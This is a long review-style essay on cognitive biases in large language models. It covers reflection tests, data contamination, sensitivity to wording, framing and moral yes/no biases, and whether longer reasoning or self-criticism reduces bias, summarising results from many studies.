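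### Errors that appeared and then disappeared

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used 200 new questions to avoid testing models on familiar ones. They included 50 variants of each of the three questions in Frederick's test, such as one about a potato and a camera that cost $1.40 together. The other 50 were semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The researchers gave all 200 questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and gave four to each of 455 people. The study appeared in Nature Computational Science in 2023, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

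| | Tempting answers, reflection questions (%) | Correct answers, reflection questions (%) | Correct answers, semantic illusions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 38 | 26 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80 | 5 | 18 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 | 59 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 96 | 88 |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they barely understood the questions. GPT-1 answered one of them with "a lot". Two small versions of GPT-3 got 15 per cent right, almost all of them widget questions, where repeating the most frequent number happens to give the right answer. Models made the human mistake only once they were fairly capable, and the next generation mostly stopped making it.

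Written reasoning explains part of the improvement. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 per cent because it often did the algebra badly. GPT-4 still got 88 per cent right when they stopped it from writing out any reasoning.

Training on similar questions could also explain the correct answers. Davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2 to 92 per cent on the widget questions after it saw two solved examples, and from 12 to 92 per cent on the lily-pad questions after seven. A model can answer every lily-pad question by subtracting one from the number of days, without any reflection. This explanation is weaker for the semantic illusions, which can't be solved with a fixed rule like that.

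Hagendorff and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings helped. They doubt size was the main cause, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training davinci-003. They could not settle the question because OpenAI had published little about how it trained the models.

### Answers learned in advance

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It is hard to detect from a model's answers, because a model may be confident in an answer it has worked out rather than memorized. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) instead measures how well a model predicts the words of the question, because a model is unlikely to predict the exact wording of a question it has never seen.

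The contamination score is low when few words in a question are hard for the model to predict, and a score below 1 is treated as a sign of contamination. An early version of the model Llama averaged −0.40 on the published reflection questions and 2.64 on rewritten ones. Training the model on the rewritten questions and their answers lowered the score to −0.83 and made its answers very accurate.

The method can miss contamination that raises accuracy, which is a serious weakness. When the researchers trained the model only to produce the answers, as developers often do in post-training, its accuracy rose but the method's score did not indicate contamination. Training on the questions alone produced a score that indicated contamination, with no gain in accuracy.

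Models are also familiar with psychological questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morals. When the key word was removed from an item, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. Most models could also identify the trait each item measures. When asked to aim for a particular score on a five- or six-point scale, GPT-5 missed it by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by about 2.

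Memorisation does not explain all of this, because anyone who understands the sentence "I worry about things" can guess that it measures anxiety and choose the answer that makes them look calm. When the models had to reconstruct items from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, their attempts were on average no closer to the originals than a general definition of the trait would be. The evidence of memorisation is therefore strong for a few models and mixed for the rest. Even without memorisation, a model that can produce any score on request could produce a particular score unasked if its training rewarded presenting itself in a certain way.

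### Changes of wording

If a model has learned the answer to a familiar question, a small change to the question should reveal this. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles to remove the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is possible because Monday is three days after Friday.

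Nine models solved 84.9 per cent of the original riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. For 100 people, the figures were 50.5 and 80.5 per cent. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. The models could not reason at length before answering, so their scores may understate what they can do.

However, *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that long reasoning did not seem to help on elementary-school problems with subtly changed conditions. Scores often fell by more than half, even for the reasoning models of the time. Even when the researchers told Mistral Large 2 to take each problem literally, it scored 55.7 on the originals and 23.4 on the modified problems, which suggests that the drop did not come only from the model correcting what it took for typing errors.

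Changes of wording affect people too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that seemingly arbitrary changes to causal reasoning problems altered the accuracy of 142 people and 46 models, and that the same items tended to be hard for both groups. Sensitivity to wording is therefore not enough to show that a model has merely memorised something, because we would not conclude that about people with the same sensitivity.

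### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Psychologists detect this by including pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Someone who answers 4 to both shows a habit of agreeing, and their answers don't indicate how anxious they are.

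*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) separates the trait from the habit with arithmetic. If F is a respondent's average answer to the first kind of item and R is the average answer to the opposite kind, then on this scale the trait is 3 + (F − R)/2 and the habit is (F + R)/2 − 3. The anxious person above has a trait score of 4 and a habit score of 0, while the person who always answers 4 has a trait score of 3 and a habit score of 1.

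Such habits accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences among 56 models in five personality traits, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences among people. The share was high for models partly because their trait scores were so similar that even a small habit made up most of the variation. The habits were weaker in the more capable models but did not disappear.

They also made poor tests look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, the fewer reversed items a test had, the more consistent the models' answers seemed (r = −0.95). On tests with almost no reversed items, standard reliability figures ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would usually take as evidence that a test measures something real.

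The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, not errors of reasoning, but the same fault could affect a bias test. If the biased answer is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will very reliably appear biased. Researchers can prevent this by switching the order of the options in half the questions.

### One model is one participant

When researchers ask a model the same question a thousand times, all the answers come from a single source. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares this to one person reading many sentences in an experiment. Treating the answers as independent, as if they came from a thousand participants, makes chance differences look significant.

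For example, suppose one model gives biased answers in 40 per cent of 500 runs, and a more capable model does so in 30 per cent. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so the models almost certainly differ on that question. But it is weak evidence that capability reduces bias, because there are only two models and they probably differ in many other ways. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only.

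### Tests built on a conflict that models may not have

Frederick's test relies on a quick answer coming to mind that slower thinking can override. The crossed-out answers are evidence that this happens in people. When a model without a chain of thought answers "5 cents", it may have had no tempting answer to override. Hagendorff and colleagues accordingly describe GPT-4's correct short answers as good intuition, whereas the test is meant to measure whether a person overrides intuition.

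The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that models often match human judgments for reasons that have nothing in common with human reasoning. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six models rate the credibility of news sources. People justified their ratings with facts and past events, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. This is weak evidence of how the models reached their ratings, because a model's justification may not describe how it reached its answer. But different processes can produce the same answer, so his main point holds for any test that scores only answers.

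### What would count as a dissociation in AI

To find out how closely capability and rationality are related in AI, researchers would have to measure each model's capability and biases separately, then correlate the two scores across models. The bias questions would have to be new to the models. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) defines a valid new reflection question as one that differs substantially from published ones and has a single correct answer and an obvious wrong one. In a test for models, the wrong answer must also be one that models tend to give, which may differ from the one people tend to give.

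Researchers could separate bias from lack of skill by adding matched questions without the tempting wrong answer, like the one about the banana and the bagel. Suppose one model gets 90 per cent of the matched questions right and 60 per cent of the tempting ones, and another gets 50 and 45 per cent. The first does better on both, but its accuracy is 30 percentage points lower on the tempting questions, while the second's is only 5 points lower. This difference would be a model's bias score. It is noisier than the two scores it comes from, so researchers would need many questions, and a second set to check that each model's bias score is reliable.

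They would also need many models. If the measured correlation across 20 models is zero, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.44, the same as the correlation between Frederick's test and the SAT. With 56 models, the upper limit is about 0.26. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A correlation near zero between bias and capability could mislead, because it would also occur if no model were biased, or if bias rose and then fell as capability grew, as the frequency of tempting answers did between GPT-1 and GPT-4. A dissociation would be convincing only if the biases were substantial, varied reliably between models and had no clear relation to capability, linear or not.

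No study here meets all these conditions. Hagendorff and colleagues used new questions, and checked that models knew the relevant facts before counting an answer to a semantic illusion as tempting. But they tested only one company's models and didn't measure capability separately. The study of 56 models has the best treatment of reliability, but it measured personality and risk preference. It also used model size and whether a model was proprietary as rough substitutes for capability. *BrainBench* (2026) scores accuracy and consistency separately on 20 kinds of trick question, but covers only eight models.

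*Recitation over Reasoning* reports a correlation of about 0.72 between models' scores on the original and modified problems, even though nearly all the models did much worse on the modified ones. The correlation is evidence against a complete dissociation, but some correlation was to be expected because both scores depend on the same basic skills.

The results on the altered riddles point weakly the other way. Of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy when the trick was removed and Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that lost the most, although both were leading models at the time. Nine models is a small sample, so this is only a reason to investigate further.

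### What a pass or a failure means

A pass on a published question shows little more than that the model can produce the right answer. A result on a new question is more informative, especially alongside the matched version:

| New question with a tempting answer | Matched question without one | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model avoids this trap, whether by reflection, good intuition or practice on similar questions |
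| Tempting answer | Right | The temptation causes the error, though perhaps not in the way it does in people |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the skill, so the error is not evidence of bias |
| Right | Wrong | The model has learned a recipe for this type of trick question |

Even the best result, in the top row, is evidence about one kind of error in questions that look like test questions. It does not show that the model would notice a similar mistake during a long task, where nothing suggests a trick.

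If a model repeatedly makes the same error on new questions, it is prone to that error, whatever the cause. When a model ignores how rare a disease is, a doctor who trusts its diagnosis will be misled, whether the model learned the mistake from human text or arrived at it some other way. Knowing the cause would help predict whether the next model will make the same mistake, but a test score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

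## Whether more capable models show fewer cognitive biases

Newer and larger language models have mostly made fewer human-like mistakes on problems with a correct answer, but their answers to some questions about what they would choose have become more like people's. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found both trends in the same twelve models.

They took sixteen questions from classic psychology experiments and asked every model each one 100 times. Ten questions are about beliefs, such as how likely an event is given some evidence. The other six are about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or a sure payment. An answer counted as rational if it fitted the standard theories of probability and choice, and as human-like if it was the mistake people most often make. The researchers compared a leading model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta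 with a smaller version and an older model from the same company.

The trend in beliefs is clearest among Google's models, and the trend in preferences is clearest among Anthropic's. The table counts the questions on which a model gave that type of answer most of the time.

| | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered as people do (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 2 | Claude 2: 1 |
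| Newer, smaller model | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 5 | Claude 3 Haiku: 3 |
| Newer, larger model | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 10 | Claude 3 Opus: 4 |

Across all four companies, the newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a belief question rationally, and 27 points more likely to give the human-like answer to a preference question. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, though the difference on preference questions was not statistically significant.

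Size is only a rough guide to capability here. The researchers treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, yet it scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

Even the larger models made some biased forecasts. In one task, six of the models had to forecast a random series from a graph. Each value in the series was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to forecast as if the fraction were larger, and might say 30. The smaller models did the same. The larger ones were close to correct for the next value, but they too overestimated when forecasting five steps ahead, where the best forecast in this example is almost zero.

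### Two descriptions of one choice

Two problems by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky show what can be wrong with a human-like preference. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure gain. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, and most people choose the gamble.

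The two problems offer the same final amounts:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Start with $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Start with $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

In expected utility theory, a person gives each level of final wealth a value, u, and picks the option with the highest average value. If her existing wealth is w, preferring the sure option in the first problem means u(w + 1,500) is greater than ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000). Preferring the gamble in the second problem means u(w + 1,500) is smaller than that sum. These can't both be true, so her choice must depend on whether the problem is worded in terms of gains or losses.

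GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this inconsistent pair of answers all 100 times, whereas Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both problems every time. The inconsistency could be harmless, because both options are worth $1,500 on average and someone who cares only about the average could pick either. But that person would switch to whichever option was worth slightly more. Reducing the sure gain from $500 to $490 would therefore test whether the models are indifferent between the options or prefer the sure one when the problem mentions gains.

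### Possible causes of the two trends

Bini and colleagues suggest that more training data and computing power helped the newer models answer belief questions correctly. They think the human-like preferences come partly from training on human ratings. They did not test either idea.

Contamination might explain both trends. Published discussions of the belief problems usually explain the right answer, while discussions of the preference problems often emphasise what most people choose. A model that learned more of this text could become more rational about beliefs and more human-like in its preferences.

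One of the researchers' attempts to reduce the biases fits this explanation. They told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, which raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. For three questions about risk, they then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid those mistakes. The share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than with the investor instruction alone. The summary may have led the models to choose as people do, despite the warning. Adding a procedure for calculating expected utility did not help either.

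The prompts named the theory, and one listed the mistakes, so these results also count against the idea that the models only needed a cue to use what they knew.

### Larger models and eight biases

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenarios varied to produce thousands of questions. OpenAI's o4-mini gave biased answers least often, 17.8 per cent of the time on average. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, gave them most often, at 57.3 per cent.

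Comparing models within one family removes some of the other differences between them. These are the shares of biased answers from three Qwen2.5 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Bias | 0.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion (%) | 72 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: favouring what one already believes | 60 | 5 | 9 |
| Availability: judging vivid events more likely | 36 | 20 | 2 |
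| Interpretation: reading a meaning into an ambiguous event | 79 | 49 | 36 |
| Framing | 70 | 64 | 44 |
| Prospect theory: giving losses more weight than gains | 59 | 38 | 37 |
| Overattribution: blaming character instead of circumstances | 54 | 40 | 33 |
| Anchoring | 44 | 42 | 24 |
| Representativeness: judging by resemblance to a stereotype | 57 | 53 | 60 |

Seven of the eight biases fell as model size increased, though by very different amounts. Most of the improvement had occurred by 32 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better on average than the 32-billion one. Knipper and colleagues found that improvement levelled off similarly across the other model families.

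In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, biased answers to the framing questions rose from 71 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter model to 84 per cent in the 9-billion one, then fell to 59 per cent in the 27-billion one. On the prospect theory questions, they rose from 54 to 67 per cent, then fell to 32 per cent. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar pattern in tempting answers to reflection questions, so a model may need some ability before it makes the mistakes people make. Comparing only the two smaller Gemma models would have suggested that capability increases these biases.

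### Human-like answers that are not errors

Representativeness, the one bias that did not fall in the Qwen2.5 family, may not be a bias. In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and the other dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to say that the second person is the therapist, on the grounds that either is equally likely. But the clothes are evidence of each person's job. If half of electricians and one in a hundred therapists wear overalls, the odds are 99 to 1 that the person in overalls is the electrician (0.5 × 0.99 against 0.01 × 0.5). A more capable model that uses this evidence will score worse.

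Some of the prospect theory questions have a similar problem. One is a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the researchers count choosing the sure 100 as biased. But someone who needs exactly 100 coins for a train ticket home would be sensible to take them.

Whether a model should share such preferences depends on whom it is choosing for. An assistant that manages a cautious person's savings should be cautious too. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that human shortcuts often work well, and that one way to decide whether a model should keep a bias is to see how well it performs in practice.

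This defence doesn't cover preferences that change with the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between a safe and a risky plan in four scenarios. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. The safe plan saves 200 for certain, while the risky plan has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Either choice is reasonable, but a model should make the same choice when the safe plan is described as letting 400 people die.

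All six models chose the safe plan much less often when the description mentioned losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was 62 points for GPT-4.1 and 60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the more capable of those two models was no less biased.

When the models could read four short notes about the plans, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 66. The notes mostly favoured the safe plan, so they may have given GPT-4.1 a good reason to choose it without making it any less sensitive to wording. Even so, the notes affected the stronger model's choices far more.

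The researchers had all six models answer directly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models and found that those trained to reason before answering were less affected by framing. These results may not predict what a model will do in real work. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) cautions that answers about lotteries may not carry over to situations where models act on their own.

### Amplified biases in moral choices

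In moral dilemmas, models have shown some biases more strongly than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people's answers with those of four leading models of the time. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would produce a better result. This preference is not clearly an error, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

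Cheung and colleagues found a further bias, towards answering "no", that led models to contradict themselves. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. It is contradictory to answer "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however such questions were worded, while the study's 490 human participants had no such tendency.

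According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, but the version that had only been pretrained did not. This is good evidence that post-training produced the biases in that model. It also means post-training can create a bias that people don't have and so could not have passed on directly through their writing.

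Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models amplify human biases, and do so more with each generation. More recent results on moral dilemmas do not support such a steady trend. Huang (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Every model had some bias in how it answered, but neither its release date nor its size predicted the type or strength of its bias.

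A "no" can reflect a preference for the word itself, for its place in the list of answers, or for rejecting what the question proposes. Huang separated these preferences by independently changing the question, the order of the answers and their labels. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no effect.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall score of −0.91, a very strong bias toward "no". Most of this came from a preference for the word itself (−0.70), and the rest from a preference for whichever answer came last (−0.21). When the answers were labelled A and B, the model had almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed.

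GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its overall score was only −0.08, so a simple test with reversed questions would have found almost nothing wrong. But with the labels A and B, it strongly tended to agree with whatever the question proposed (0.42), so it leaned toward approving when asked whether it approved and toward opposing when asked whether it opposed.

These biases may come more from the answer format than from moral judgment. When Huang let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the answers, the decisions closely matched the models' ratings of each option (a typical correlation of 0.87). Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices. A format bias still matters to anyone who acts on a yes-or-no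 answer, but it is poor evidence that a model has bad values.

### Biases that fall, persist or reverse

Fairly capable models have remained sensitive to the order of options. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30, 56 and 66 per cent of cases respectively. On opinion questions, all three picked the first option more than three-quarters of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Prompts designed to reduce bias helped a lot on the opinion questions but slightly lowered accuracy on tests of judgment such as anchoring.

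The researchers also tried to reduce the biases in the two open models, Llama and Qwen, by finding patterns of internal activity that accompany each bias and weakening them. This cut biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. Llama's performance on other tests hardly changed, so at least some of its biases could be reduced without much loss of capability. Qwen's scores on those tests fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted its judgment biases.

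More recent models also remain biased when they grade other models' answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.8 on a test of authority bias, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B scored 0.51.

| Change in larger or newer models | Biases | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Errors about probability, availability, confirmation | Bini and colleagues; Knipper and colleagues |
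| Rises, then falls | Framing and loss aversion in the Gemma 2 family | Knipper and colleagues |
| No clear trend | Effects of wording, labels and order | Chandramouli and Gernand; Huang |
| Rises | Human-like preferences about risk and time, in models up to 2024 | Bini and colleagues |
| Reverses | The pull toward "no" in Claude Sonnet | Huang |

The lean reversed between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which leaned slightly toward "yes", with overall scores of 0.07 and 0.12 in two settings. This is an improvement because the new lean is much weaker. A score of 0.91 would have made Sonnet 5 as unreliable as its predecessor, since its answers would have depended just as much on the question's wording.

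Overcorrection can also make a model look unbiased. Suppose a model estimates a risk at 40 per cent when the prompt contains no other number. When the prompt includes an irrelevant high number, the model estimates 50 per cent on half of the questions, but on the other half it overcorrects and estimates 30 per cent. The average shift is zero, even though every estimate moved by 10 points. Researchers therefore need to report the size of the individual shifts as well as the average shift.

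### Comparison with the human pattern

Models appear to have the same strengths and weaknesses as people. More intelligent people do better on problems that are explicitly about probability, but studies conflict on whether they are less prone to framing and anchoring. Similarly, as models become more capable, they improve most clearly on problems with a correct answer but remain sensitive to wording.

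But the human explanation fits the models poorly. Ability seems to help people when they can see the relevant comparison. Bini and colleagues put both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems in the same prompt, so the models could compare them, yet three of the four leading models answered inconsistently every time. The prompt told them to treat the problems separately, but someone who cared only about final wealth would still have given the same answer to both.

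Models have also improved on tasks where higher intelligence gives people little advantage, such as the four-card selection task. Three of the four leading models solved it every time, though much of this may be due to familiarity with such a famous puzzle.

The studies also don't measure the same relationship, because most compare models by size or release date rather than by a separate test of ability. The few knowledge scores that Bini and colleagues list suggest that the two comparisons could lead to different conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost the same on MMLU, at 81.9 and 81.0, but Pro answered twice as many belief questions rationally. GPT-4 scored higher than both, at 86.5, and answered eight of the ten belief questions rationally.

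The gap between intelligence and rationality is therefore different in models than in people. People often seem to have an ability that could prevent the error but not use it. Many of a model's errors of belief shrink as its ability grows, while some of its inconsistent choices seem to come from post-training. If so, whether the next model makes those choices will depend more on what its developer rewards than on how capable it is.

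## Whether built-in deliberation and reflection improve a model's judgment

Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that it wants to cultivate "good judgment and sound values". People seldom check an answer that feels right or look hard for the case against their own opinion. A developer can make a model do both every time by giving it room to reason before each answer, telling it to criticise its first attempt, or training it on examples of careful thinking. If people's biases persist mainly because they don't stop to think, a model that always does should have fewer of them.

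Hagendorff and colleagues found that written reasoning helped older models avoid the tempting wrong answers on reflection questions. But those questions can be answered with a few lines of algebra, unlike the question of how much a manager should spend on a new product.

### Longer thinking and six biases

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the idea on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation and escalation of commitment, which is closely related to the sunk-cost effect. Each decision had a neutral version and a version designed to induce the bias, for example by mentioning an irrelevant number. Models answered each version ten times, on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

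The bias score is the difference between the two average answers, divided by the range of the scale:

s = k × (average with the manipulation − average without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's answers usually do. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5 normally and 7 after it reads an irrelevant high number. Its score is (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. If its average had fallen to 3 instead, the score would be −0.2.

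Kraishan sent 12,350 requests to seven models from four developers and compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answered directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so their counterparts were related models, which may differ in other ways.

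In all four families, the reasoning model's scores were slightly further from zero. The average difference was 0.031 (95 per cent interval −0.010 to 0.074), on scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.30, and could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The study is therefore evidence against reasoning having reduced bias by even a tenth in scenarios like these, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes bias worse.

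Kraishan also raised the limit on how long the models could reason, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The models mostly didn't use the extra room:

| Average tokens of reasoning used | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

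DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the lowest limit on reasoning, and GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same short time whatever the limit was. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found that bias did not reliably fall as token use rose in any of them. This is good evidence that allowing a model to think for longer doesn't make it less biased, but much weaker evidence about the effect of actually thinking for longer, because the models stopped early, much as people stop once they feel sure.

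The direction of the scores complicates the result. Only anchoring matched the human bias, averaging 0.163. Framing averaged −0.336, the opposite of the human pattern. Loss aversion averaged −0.586, though scores varied widely across its five scenarios. Kraishan points out that always choosing the option with the highest expected value would produce the same reversal. If that explains it, the two versions of those scenarios differ in a way that should affect the choice, and the study counts some correct arithmetic as bias. Loss aversion contributes about 0.10 (0.586/6) to the average distance from zero, around a third of the total, so a model could reason better and still score worse.

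Anchoring is the clearer case because an irrelevant number shouldn't change anyone's answer. The estimates of all seven models shifted toward the number, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift.

A one-line instruction may have helped more. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios. The result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .057), but with only five scenarios it could hardly have been stronger, because all five would move in the same direction 6.25 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵) even if the instruction had no effect. A more serious reservation is that the effect was small. Anchoring fell by an average of 0.015, so about nine-tenths of it remained.

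The study used only five scenarios per bias, and none of the models was among the strongest available by the time it came out. Framing may also be an exception to the general pattern. Like the reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, two that Knipper and colleagues tested were less affected by framing, but those two were no better on the other biases.

### When putting thoughts into words does harm

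Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they have to explain their thinking. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave six such tasks to the leading models of the time, with and without a chain of thought. On three of the tasks, the models did worse with a chain of thought.

In one task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed the hidden rules of an artificial grammar and had to say whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned first. Guessing would be right half the time. In another task, which was to recognise a face among similar ones, all six models tested did worse after reasoning, though for one the drop could have been chance.

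The third task is the most relevant to judgment. Models had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, and were told the right answer after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so a model could memorize the answers instead. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned all ten labels in about three rounds. With a chain of thought it needed 12.5 rounds on average, and often still hadn't learned them all when the experiment stopped at 15. It got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the one feature, even though the correct labels for all ten were in the text it was reading. People who have to explain the labels make the same mistake, because explaining leads them to look for a general rule.

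Strongly worded instructions to match the number plates removed the disadvantage. The model could reason its way to the right method but didn't do so by default.

On the other three tasks, the models didn't share the human weakness. People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they first explain how both could be true. Reasoning first raised GPT-4o's score on one set of these problems from 53 to 94 per cent, perhaps because it had been trained on a great deal of formal logic, while the human participants had been chosen for having no training in it. Reasoning also helped most models choose the best of four flats from a long list of features, which overloads human memory but remains available to a model. It made no clear difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, where people do better by imagining the movement.

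Human psychology was a useful but imperfect guide to where reasoning would lower models' accuracy. To check whether chance could explain the average drop across their six tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought. None of the samples had as large an average drop.

Those models are now old, but newer ones can lose accuracy too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B did better without its thinking mode on some tasks about the letters in words, while the mode made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. In *BrainBench*, extended thinking helped with questions where a speaker's meaning differs from the literal one, but hurt on some trick questions where the model changed a correct first answer. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy typically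 rises with the length of reasoning up to a point, then falls.

### Self-criticism without a standard

A model that rereads its answer can improve it only if it can tell a mistake from a correct step. Otherwise it may change right answers as readily as wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80 times out of 100, and on review it corrects half of its 20 errors but also changes an eighth of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones. It gains ten correct answers and loses ten, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

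*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning went with more failures in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. This was partly because ambiguous questions led models to keep widening their search and to make harmful self-corrections. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra thinking caused some of the failures, rather than hard questions simply taking longer.

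Given a list of possible answers, the models also often started from one option and looked for a way to justify it, which resembles motivated reasoning. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the list helped, and made them better at resisting the wrong options. This small change in the order of steps removes the conclusion that the model would otherwise try to justify.

Reasoning can also affect which evidence a model sees. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* studies models that use search and other tools. Its 2026 error analysis includes cases where a model without a thinking step found the answer with a neutral search query. With the thinking step, the model recalled something it already believed and searched for confirmation. These are individual examples listed alongside other kinds of failure, so they don't show how common the problem is.

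Arguing for each possible answer before choosing one is similar to considering the opposite, and it had mixed results, as described earlier. The models in Pecher's study improved when different models criticized their answers, but not when they revised on their own.

### The proposal for wise machines

Johnson and colleagues consider the ability to manage one's own thinking the core of wisdom, and they want developers to train it in models. They distinguish strategies for solving a problem from strategies for choosing among them. For example, a doctor could sensibly follow either the rule "trust your own judgment" or the rule "trust people who know more", and needs wisdom to know which one suits a particular patient.

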